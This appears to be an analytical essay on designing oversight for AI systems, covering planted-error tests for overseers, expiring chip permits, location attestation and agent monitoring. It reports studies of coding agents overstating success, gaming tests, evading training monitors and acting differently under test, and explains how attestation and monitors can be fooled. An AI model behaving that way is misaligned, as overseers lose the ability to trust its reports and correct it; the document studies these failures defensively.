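Suppose an overseer catches all 59 errors planted in a test. If the overseer's miss rate were 5%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, and a higher miss rate would make a perfect score less likely. The result therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 5%.

| Errors planted | Errors missed | Miss rate supported with 95% confidence |
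|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | Below 10% |
| 59 | 0 | Below 5% |
| 93 | 1 | Below 5% |
| 299 | 0 | Below 1% |

If one request in 100 is a test and the overseer answers 100 requests a day, 59 tests take 59 working days. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take more than a year. A company could plant errors more often, but doing so would take more of the overseer's time and make the tests easier to recognise.

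The calculation depends on the tests resembling real errors. If all 59 involve deleting files, they don't measure how often the overseer would miss a leak of private data. The overseer must also be unable to tell that they are tests. If 30 are recognisable, only the other 29 are evidence of attention, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

The miss rate also has to stay roughly constant, which seems unlikely if attention declines over a session. Some tests should therefore come late in a shift. Their timing should also be unpredictable, because drivers learned the timing of their cars' reminders within weeks. The company has to count every result. If 20 overseers each miss 5% of errors and all take the test, at least one will probably get a perfect score by luck.

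Anthropic's study gave each tester one planted command, so it measured how well the group performed on average. To learn whether a particular overseer is reliable, a company has to test that person many times.

### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The Act, adopted in 2024, originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date depends on that amendment and on the type of system, and companies can check it in the current consolidated text.

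The article requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must let overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must help them stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

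These requirements mostly cover what an overseer needs in order to pay attention. A regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if the overseer approves everything, but neither article sets a maximum miss rate or requires planted tests. An overseer could have the training, a clear display and a stop button, and still approve every request without reading it.

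## Can an AI system's permission to run be made to lapse unless renewed?

A stop button works only if somebody presses it and the command reaches the machine. With an expiring permit, the AI system or the chips it runs on will stop at a set time unless an authority renews the permit. The authority might be a company's safety team, a national regulator or a treaty body. The renewal represents that authority's decision to let the system keep running.

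Most published proposals build the expiring permit into AI chips. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that a chip needs a dead-man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place.

### From licences to off-switches

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that relies on firmware, the low-level software built into a device. A regulator signs a licence that allows a chip a certain amount of computing. The chip records its work and halts when it has used up the allowance, unless it finds another valid licence in its memory. Petrie suggests storing several licences so that chips don't stop unnecessarily.

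*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licences to temporary passwords and adds a milder penalty, which is to run a chip at reduced capacity once its licence expires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using licences much more widely. Governments or an international body could then pause large AI training runs, even on chips already in use, by refusing to renew the licences.

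Firmware may give way to a skilled physical attack on a single weak point. Petrie's 2025 design therefore spreads the check across thousands of small circuits in each chip, called security blocks. Each block performs some simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner would probably pass to the authority.
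2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance, and at zero the block stops doing its job.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The allowance counts operations, so a chip that is switched on but idle uses none of it. An authority that refuses a renewal therefore knows how much more work the chip can do, but not when it will stop.

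*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes a still broader proposal for a general security system for AI chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the options, concludes that enforcement built into hardware "remains largely theoretical".

### One renewal, step by step

In Petrie's exchange, the authority proves to the chip that a licence is genuine and new. The chip's random number tells the authority nothing about where the chip is or what software it runs. To find out more, the authority can send a challenge of its own. It picks a fresh random number, and the device returns a code computed from four things:

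```
code = f(secret key, random number, counter, software measurement)
```

f is a standard cryptographic function, designed so that nobody can produce the right code without the key. The counter goes up by one with each reply. The measurement is a short fingerprint of the device's software. Trusted start-up code computes it before the software runs, and even a tiny change to the software changes the fingerprint. Engineers call this kind of report software attestation.

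The device sends the counter and the measurement along with the code. The authority holds a copy of the key, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the results. It also checks that the counter has gone up and that the measurement matches software on its approved list. If all three checks pass, it issues the next permit.

| Part of the reply | What a correct reply shows | What could still be wrong |
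|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Something with this device's key replied | Somebody has copied the key |
| Random number | The reply is new, not a recording | The device answers automatically, whatever else it is doing |
| Counter | The reply came after those with lower numbers | Earlier replies went missing for an unknown reason |
| Software measurement | The device loaded approved software | The approved software has a fault, or something changed after loading |

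The counter is useful even when every challenge is fresh, because it can reveal a copied device. If the authority accepts reply number 812 and then receives number 640, two devices may be using the same key, or somebody may have restored an old copy of the device's memory.

None of the four parts shows that the system is behaving well. Suppose an AI agent running approved software starts deleting a customer's files. It still has the right key, its counter still goes up, and its measurement still matches. Including the AI model in the measurement wouldn't help, because the same model can act safely on one instruction and disastrously on another.

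The returned permit has a similar limit. Its signature shows that the signer had access to the signing key, but the signer could be an attentive official or a script that signs every request. The random number rules out a replay of an old permit, but not a machine that produces each new renewal by itself, like the automatic horn at Hoxie or a timer routine that answers a watchdog's questions.

### Timing a reply to locate a chip

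A timed challenge can also give a chip's rough location. A trusted server sends the challenge and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives four milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the chip can be no more than 600 km away. The real distance is usually much shorter, because signals travel more slowly in optical fibre and network equipment adds delays.

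According to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, the former engineer Tim Fist expects this method to show which country a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that it is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That could distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two neighbouring data centres.

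A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, which could wrongly stop the chip if its permit depended on location. A chip could also seem closer than it is, because the distance limit applies to whatever device computed the reply, and another device could do that if it had the chip's key. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted.

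Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in a banned country can rent computing time over the internet on a chip in a permitted country, and the chip will pass every location check.

### Chips that report, not chips that stop

Location checks are much closer to widespread use than off-switches. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants the checks made mandatory, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips.

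On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The tool maps a customer's chips, monitors their health and verifies their integrity cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool estimates the chips' location from server data and message delays.

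These functions give information to customers and, through audits, to the American government. None of them stops a chip that fails to report. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

American legislation has moved in the same direction. Bill Foster, a congressman and physicist who has designed chips, originally told Reuters he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, focuses on tracking. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a draft that avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

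A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. The department could choose among several methods, including location checks based on timed messages and periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled audit. This objection holds if audits are predictable, but the text would also allow surprise visits.

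The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad suggests some form of tracking is practical.

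On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, the combined package was not yet law.

### How long should a permit last?

If an authority can withdraw permission only by refusing the next renewal, the system keeps running after the authority's decision until the current permit expires. For a permit of length T, this delay is at most T, and it averages T/2 if the decision is equally likely to come at any point in the permit's life.

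With hourly permits, a system keeps running for half an hour on average after its operator decides not to renew. An agent that takes one action every five seconds would take 360 more actions in that time, so an operator who can still reach the system should also send an ordinary stop command.

Shorter permits reduce this delay but give renewals more chances to fail. Suppose 10,000 devices renew every hour, each device gets three tries, and each try has an independent 1% chance of failing. All three fail once in a million renewals (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). The devices make 87.6 million renewals a year, so about 88 false stops occur.

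| Permit length | Average delay after withdrawal | Renewals a year | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 5.3 billion | 5,256 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 87.6 million | 88 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 3.65 million | 4 |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 521,000 | 0.5 |

At 88 stops a year among 10,000 devices, any one device would stop about once a century. But AI developers often train a model on thousands of chips working in step, where one stopped chip can hold up the rest. If all 10,000 devices were working on the same job, it would be interrupted about every four days.

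The calculation also depends heavily on the tries being independent. A network fault that blocks the first try will often still be there for the second. If each retry had a 50% chance of failing after a failed first try, one renewal in 400 would fail, and the 10,000 devices would have 219,000 false stops a year instead of 88. Spreading the tries over the hour would help with brief faults, but not with long ones. If the authority's servers went down for two hours, every device with an hourly permit would stop.

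Devices can survive longer outages by renewing early. Suppose each device has a one-day permit and replaces it after 12 hours. An outage shorter than 12 hours then stops no devices, because each has at least 12 hours left when the outage begins. But a device whose permission is withdrawn keeps running for between 12 and 24 hours. The average is 18 hours, compared with 12 if devices renew only when their permits expire.

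Petrie suggests dealing with outages by making licences last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. That would suit a government trying to make stolen chips useless, since a thief gains little from a few days' computing, but it would be far too slow for a company trying to stop an agent that is already doing damage.

Long licences don't cover every outage either. In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a data centre that lost both its electricity and its network connection could not resume work when only the electricity came back.

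### Who signs two billion licences a day?

As with other liveness checks, false stops are much easier to notice than false passes, so an authority will hear many complaints about permits that lapsed and few about permits it renewed too readily. It will probably respond by having software approve renewals by default.

The number of renewals is also a reason to automate them. With 10,000 devices and hourly permits, an authority would receive 240,000 requests a day. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would occupy 83 people for an eight-hour shift. Petrie's illustration of a larger scheme has a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day, for a total of two billion licences a day. People could approve whole data centres at once, but software would have to sign the licences.

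Website owners already rely on automatic renewal. The nonprofit Let's Encrypt issues certificates that help browsers confirm they have reached the right website, and it chose a 90-day lifetime for them partly to encourage automatic renewal. Automation works well here because the certificate shows that its holder controls a web address, which software can test at each renewal.

Automatic renewal of an AI permit could likewise confirm a chip's location or its software measurement, but not that somebody had looked at what the system was doing and decided to let it continue. If the permit is meant to show that somebody made that decision, automatic renewal defeats its purpose, and the system runs until somebody remembers to intervene, as it would with a stop button.

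The permit would still be useful against theft, because a stolen chip that can't obtain renewals eventually stops. No country has run such a scheme on a large scale, so the drift towards automatic approval is a prediction, but the 2024 firmware design already reflects the pressure to avoid interruptions. It does so by issuing spare licences in advance, so a chip with a week's supply could work for another week after the authority decided to stop renewing.

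Requiring a person to approve renewals doesn't guarantee that they will think about the decision either, because an official could renew all 10,000 devices by clicking once an hour out of habit.

### The power to stop every chip

Whoever controls the signing keys could stop other people's chips for political or commercial reasons, or under threat. Someone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips, storing backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

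Sharing the power to sign makes theft harder but a shutdown easier. If four of five countries must sign, a thief needs four keys, but any two countries can stop every chip by refusing. If only three must sign, stopping the chips takes three refusals, but a thief needs only three keys. The countries would have to decide whether theft or a shutdown worries them more.

Countries outside the group have less reason to accept such a scheme. Even the American bills, which would not create shared control over a switch, have met resistance abroad. Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

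### What the messages might carry

Companies may also worry that a chip could leak data when it requests a licence. Petrie acknowledges this concern, especially for data centres kept off the internet for security, and estimates that the random numbers the chip sends total about 10 kilobytes. That is more than enough to hold a password or an encryption key, and an owner can't tell by looking whether random-looking digits contain one.

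Independent inspection of the chip's design would partly reassure owners, but only those who trusted the inspectors. Location checks could be done more simply, through on-site audits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that the Chip Security Act would allow these, so an offline data centre would not have to send any messages. But audits happen much less often than messages, and someone could move a chip between one audit and the next.

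### Chips in hostile hands

A permit fails if someone disables the hardware that enforces it, and a thief can work on a stolen chip for months. Petrie proposes putting thousands of circuits on the chip, each able to stop it, so that a thief would have to disable them one by one. Each attempt would risk damaging the parts around the circuit. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up only about 0.5% of the space on an Nvidia H100.

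This defends well against attacks that must defeat each block separately, but much less well against a mistake that all the blocks share or a weakness in the cryptography they all use. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs in each chip, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography at all.

The same redundancy could cause false stops. If one block in a million failed each year and any single failure spoiled a chip's results, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance of failing each year. Among 10,000 chips, about 100 would fail each year, slightly more than the 88 false stops from hourly renewals. A new licence would not repair the failed chips. Petrie replies that chipmakers already control this kind of risk in many other components.

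It would take years to find out whether they could do so here. Companies would first have to design and manufacture chips with the blocks, and replacing the old chips would then take longer still. Until that happened, the chips already in use could keep running without a permit.

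## How should oversight signals for AI systems be designed?

Chips that stop working without a permit are years away, but people supervise most AI systems through ordinary messages, test results and approvals, which designers can improve now. The lessons from trains, factories and servers apply only to the extent that AI systems resemble the people and machines in those cases.

### How far does the comparison with people hold?

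An AI agent doesn't fall asleep or feel the discomfort that might tempt a driver to wedge down a pedal. But a driver has to make some effort to produce even a false signal, whereas an agent can write "all tests pass" as easily as "three tests fail".

Coding agents' reports of their own work are often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 of these reports with records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that users had challenged, the most common fault was overstated success. One agent told a user that it had fixed a database error, but its new routine discarded every instruction it should have run. The user discovered this only by restarting the server.

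An agent's own tests can be nearly as uninformative. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents extend software features in stages and ran hidden tests after each stage. The agents finished 73.8% of stages with a passing test of their own. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that an agent's last test passed in about 77% of the successful stages and 70% of the failed ones. By the arithmetic used earlier for drivers, a pass therefore lowers the odds of a fault by only about 9%.

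Models also learn to satisfy checks differently from drivers, who learned through weeks or years of use. A model in training can make thousands of attempts, and each one adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends on a signal, training can teach the model to produce the signal rather than meet the condition it stands for. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a small model trained under penalties from a monitor could learn to get past it, even if the monitor had been highly accurate beforehand.

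Training can also strengthen a signal. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers check it for warning signs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that made their answers easier to predict. The model attempted each question several times, and the method compared how likely each answer was given its own reasoning with how likely it was, on average, given the reasoning from all the attempts. Reasoning that would have fitted any answer equally well earned no reward. The training did not use a monitor, so the model could not learn the weaknesses of a particular one.

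The researchers tried this on a model whose reasoning had become less informative after it was trained to keep it short. On one set of science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost quality, as rated by another AI model, and kept 80% of the reduction in length. The researchers acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning. Still, the result suggests that rewarding a signal is most dangerous when the reward comes from the check itself.

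AI systems are much easier to record and test than people. The Waterfall investigators had to ask volunteers to imitate an unconscious driver, but an AI developer can rerun a real situation with a different model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers did this with about 1.3 million conversations from users who had allowed it. They removed identifying details, kept the start of each conversation and had a new model write the next reply. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the replays had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

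AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, just as Canadian engineers stopped weighting their pedals when a supervisor rode with them. Replays also reduce this problem. Models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replays as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

Detecting rare faults takes many tests. By the earlier arithmetic for planted errors, an overseer must catch 2,995 in a row to support the claim that it misses fewer than 0.1%. A human given one planted error each working day would need about 12 years, while an AI reviewer could probably finish in a day. But the tests would have to cover different kinds of error, since catching 2,995 versions of one mistake is little evidence that a reviewer would catch others.

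A replay can also give wrong predictions. OpenAI's method predicted that one kind of misbehaviour would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, apparently because the replay did not reproduce the working environment closely enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a replay cannot include requests that users never made because the old system was too slow. An agent with new abilities will probably attract new kinds of request, and some of its faults may appear only in response to them.

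### Take the signal from the work, and measure it elsewhere

Designers should derive the oversight signal from the task itself wherever they can. A throttle movement is better evidence of driving than a press of a reset button, and working software is better evidence of programming than a message reporting good progress. But such a signal measures only part of the task, and a driver or an AI agent can do that part while failing at the rest. The Manchester tram driver kept moving his lever after he had lost awareness of where he was. Similarly, *Building to the Test* (2026) reports that when coding agents could use the test while they worked, they passed it but left the library the user had requested unused or missing.

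The measurement should also come from outside the supervised system. A status message that the agent writes has the same weakness as a watchdog reset from a timer routine. An outside check also fails if it monitors the wrong part. *Muslim* (2026), a paper about an Arabic voice assistant for questions on Islam, reports that the assistant's website could keep working while the computer running the assistant had gone silent. The assistant's developers made that computer send a heartbeat to a separate monitor and added error reports for faults that a healthy heartbeat could not reveal.

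An outside reviewer can still depend on the agent for its information. In a small pilot in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent made repeated changes, whose effects were measured with simulated users that the agent could not access. The agent described all 54 changes as improvements, but 56% had no effect or made the result worse. When a stronger AI judge that could read the agent's whole output decided which changes to accept, 44% of those it accepted made the result worse. On a second task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge accepted no false improvements.

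A more capable reviewer may help less than one that can see the results of an AI agent's work. For example, a company that wants faster customer service should measure waiting times instead of asking an AI reviewer whether the agent's plan looks effective. The company still has to choose the right result to measure, because waiting times would also fall if customers gave up calling.

### Unpredictable checks that a person has to answer

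Tesla drivers learned when to expect reminders, so a check should vary in its timing and, where possible, its content. For AI systems, this can mean using hidden tests and fresh data. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long programming tasks, gives agents visible tests for most tasks to help them find their mistakes, but scores the finished work with stricter hidden tests. Some hidden tests repeat the work on data the agent has not seen.

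Wong and colleagues found some support for unpredictability in training. They simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These monitors prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or greater accuracy, whose mistakes followed a pattern. They created the random mistakes by altering correct labels, so nobody yet has a practical monitor whose mistakes are random. Random timing also doesn't help with a kind of fault that no test includes.

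If a signal is meant to show a person's decision, automation shouldn't answer for them. At Hoxie, the horn kept the alerter quiet without any action by the engineer. Software can be the better reviewer, as when Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, but the log should then record the software as the approver. The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting what agents are doing, has a field for this, which identifies the source of each status event. Even a correct record can't show whether a named person read the request or pasted it into a chatbot and copied the answer.

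People bypass checks that get in the way, so a good check should place little burden on an honest user. For an AI system, one way to reduce that burden is to make failure an acceptable answer. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave a small model programming tasks with tests that no correct program could pass. When the instructions forbade changing the tests and invited the model to say if they could not all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs. Without the invitation, it declared the task done in 4 of 12, though it disclosed the problem each time. In half of those runs, the model was also warned that reporting failure would block a release, so the invitation may not explain the whole difference.

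Ghosh then tested a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 60 impossible tasks. It passed 22, which it could do only by cheating. Adding a sentence saying that an AI would later review the work cut the number to 8, and saying that a person would review it cut the number to 6. A plain instruction not to use the trick cut it to 1. A clear instruction therefore worked at least as well as telling the model that its work would be reviewed.

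Asking a direct question also took little effort and was useful. When Ghosh asked the models for a final report on what they had changed, they disclosed all 55 cases of cheating found in the main study. Two of the three models had mentioned none of their 52 cases before he asked. This record of disclosure is much better than the one Yang and colleagues found in ordinary work, so honest answers in this experiment may not carry over to messier tasks. Making a check easier to answer can also make it easier to fake, because even a system that has done nothing can easily send a one-word status.

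### Test the false passes, and cap the harm

State Rail routinely tested the dead-man pedal, but never with a limp leg resting on it. Whoever installs a check on an AI system should create the condition the check is meant to catch and see whether the check reacts. For example, they could freeze an agent's main program while leaving its heartbeat running, or give a reviewer a report that contains a known falsehood.

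The test has to check whether a planted fault changes the final decision. Anthropic describes early AI evaluators that found real faults in another agent's software but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. A test that counted only the faults they found would have given those evaluators a good score. For monitors used in training, *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) recommends a separate check of what the model does. A low reading can mean that the model behaves well or that the monitor misses the problem, and only the separate check can show which. Tests that use planted faults still cover only the faults that testers think of.

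Because some false passes will remain, the system also needs independent limits. Croydon's trams have beacons that slow them whether or not the driver is awake. An AI agent can have a spending limit, an account that cannot delete customer data, and backups that it cannot change. These limits must not depend on the agent or on the computer it controls, or they may fail with it, as the Clementine spacecraft's limit on thruster firing did. An agent can still do damage within its limits, such as by spending its whole budget on a program that calculates the wrong tax.

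### A week-long software task

Suppose a company gives an agent seven days to rewrite its billing program in another programming language. At first, the only check is a heartbeat every ten seconds from a separate thread. By the end of the week, the company will have received 60,480 heartbeats, none of which is evidence that the new program can calculate an invoice. The company then adds one measure at a time:

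| Measure | False pass it removes | False pass that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain heartbeat | None | The agent's main program is stuck, but the heartbeat continues |
| Heartbeat from the main program, with a count of completed steps | The stuck program | The agent repeats the same failed step |
| A separate server runs the visible tests every four hours | Repetition that looks like progress | The code works only for the visible tests |
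| Hidden tests of the whole program every night, with new invoices | Code written only for the visible tests | The agent damages something outside the program |
| A log of every command, kept where the agent can't edit it | A report that leaves out or misstates an action | A reviewer approves without reading |
| Daily review by a named person, with occasional planted faults | Approval out of habit | A mistake that nobody tests for or notices |
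| No access to live customer data, a fixed budget and protected backups | None, but they limit the harm | Faults within those limits |

The first two measures follow the draft by Gosmar and colleagues. The server would mark this agent as unreachable after 25 seconds without a heartbeat, or two and a half intervals. It would mark the agent as stalled if the count of completed steps stopped rising for longer than a set limit during active work. If compiling the program takes 40 minutes and the limit is 30, every compilation will look like a stall.

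A count of completed steps can't detect repetition, because each failed attempt may still include completed steps. The monitor in *AutoSOTA* (2026), a system that automates AI research, tracks the agent's commands and their results from outside. For instance, it can recognise repeated attempts to install the same failing component and instruct the agent to try another approach or give up.

Nightly tests should cover the whole program, even when the agent is working on only one part. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 69 of the 273 runs that passed the tests of their last stage failed when the researchers tested the whole feature. If these tests ran only at the end of the week, an error on Monday could spoil much of the week's work. The agents passed the tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a successful stage, but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failed one,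 and they hardly ever noticed the earlier failure.

The log is useful only if something reviews it. In Ghosh's study, an AI judge caught all 55 cases of cheating, while fixed rules applied to the outside records caught 27. The judge did equally well with only the final reports, because the models had admitted the cheating there. If an agent reported less honestly, the judge would need the log.

The company also has to decide what happens when a check fails. Stopping the agent for good would waste the work it has done, and restarting it might repeat an action such as sending an invoice. *LoopSkill* (2026) describes a system that first looks up whether a lost action took place, then pauses if the answer is unclear. That is safer than guessing, but a pause from 11 at night until 9 in the morning would take up 6% of the agent's week.

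This checking costs money. When Anthropic compared a lone agent with a team that included a planner and an evaluator, the team cost over 20 times as much, but its software worked, while the main feature of the lone agent's software did not. With a later model, the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks that the model could already do well alone. A company might reasonably skip the daily review for a small internal tool, but a billing program that charges thousands of customers warrants every measure in the table.

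### When each watcher relies on the other

Adding a second reviewer can make oversight worse if each reviewer pays less attention because the other is there. The guard at Waterfall, for example, was a second watcher who expected the driver to brake. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, both will miss only 1%. If reduced attention raises each reviewer's miss rate to 40%, both will miss 16%, which is more than the 10% that one careful reviewer would miss.

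*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem, known as diffusion of responsibility, in teams of AI agents. It builds on *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that teams served business goals better than single agents did but behaved less ethically or safely.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers made it impossible to meet both, so what the agents sacrificed showed their priorities. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal required treating at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge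 $500, so treating only those 27 already brought the average to $1,445.

In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that used the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave on another.

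To find out why, an AI model read the transcripts of every run. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Agents tended to stay within their own part of the job, even when they saw a problem elsewhere. This is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites others' work without permission can also cause trouble. The next table shows the average change in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team.

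| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Share of gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the document before dividing the work, to set out what the complete program had to achieve. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts, but not more likely to test the whole. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. Group chat helped with some models, but its average gain could have been due to chance. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close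 the gap, even when the instructions emphasised safety. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible didn't reliably close it either.

The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good in the sepsis task and weaker in the news task, where the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The AI model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. All five models were from Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work.

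Applying this result to overseers is an extrapolation, because these agents were building something together. It would mean naming one lead reviewer, either a person or an agent, who must check the whole system and has the power to stop it. Other reviewers could still look for particular faults, but they should record their findings before they see anyone else's. Since everyone may come to rely on the lead, planted faults should test the lead as well.

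### Should faking cost as much as doing?

A signal that nobody can fake is realistic for only a few narrow claims. A cryptographic reply can show that something holds a particular key, and a test can show that a program gives the right answer to a particular question. No such signal exists for claims such as "the overseer understood this request" or "the agent is behaving well", because the signal is separate from the condition it is meant to indicate.

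A weaker standard is that faking the signal should take at least as much effort as doing what it stands for. Somebody who only wants to save effort would then have no reason to fake it. Anwar and colleagues aimed at something similar when they made it harder for a model to give its written reasoning a private meaning, without claiming to make this impossible. Under this standard, designers can improve a check by making faking harder or honest work easier.

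For a system that learns from rewards, the relevant comparison is between the rewards for cheating and for an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues estimated that under a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, cheating on a programming task earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The model's later performance was consistent with that difference.

In a simplified version, success earns one point, and so does a fake that nobody catches. A caught fake earns nothing. If an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time, the check has to catch more than 65% of fakes to make honesty pay better. Harder tasks need a stricter check, unless the system also earns something for admitting failure:

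| Chance that an honest attempt succeeds | Fakes to catch if admitting failure earns nothing | Fakes to catch if admitting failure earns 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than 50% | More than 40% |
| 35% | More than 65% | More than 52% |
| 5% | More than 95% | More than 76% |
| 0% | Even catching all only makes them equal | More than 80% |

On an impossible task, a system can expect more reward from faking success than from honest work, even if the fake will probably be caught. This is one reason to give some credit for admitting failure. The credit has to stay small, or the system may give up on tasks it could have finished. A penalty for caught fakes would also help, but it would also punish honest work that the check mistook for a fake.

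One objection to the standard is that a fake can be reused. Suppose an overseer needs a minute to read each request properly and an hour to write a script that approves them all. The script takes 60 times as long as one honest review, but it saves time from the sixty-first request onwards. Designers should therefore compare the effort of faking and of honest review over months of use, and change the content of the checks often enough that an old fake stops working.

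The standard also fails against people who have reasons beyond saving effort to fake the signal. A thief with a stolen chip, or someone trying to sabotage a company, may willingly spend more resources on a fake than the honest signal would require. In those cases, an independent limit matters more than the resources needed to fake the signal.

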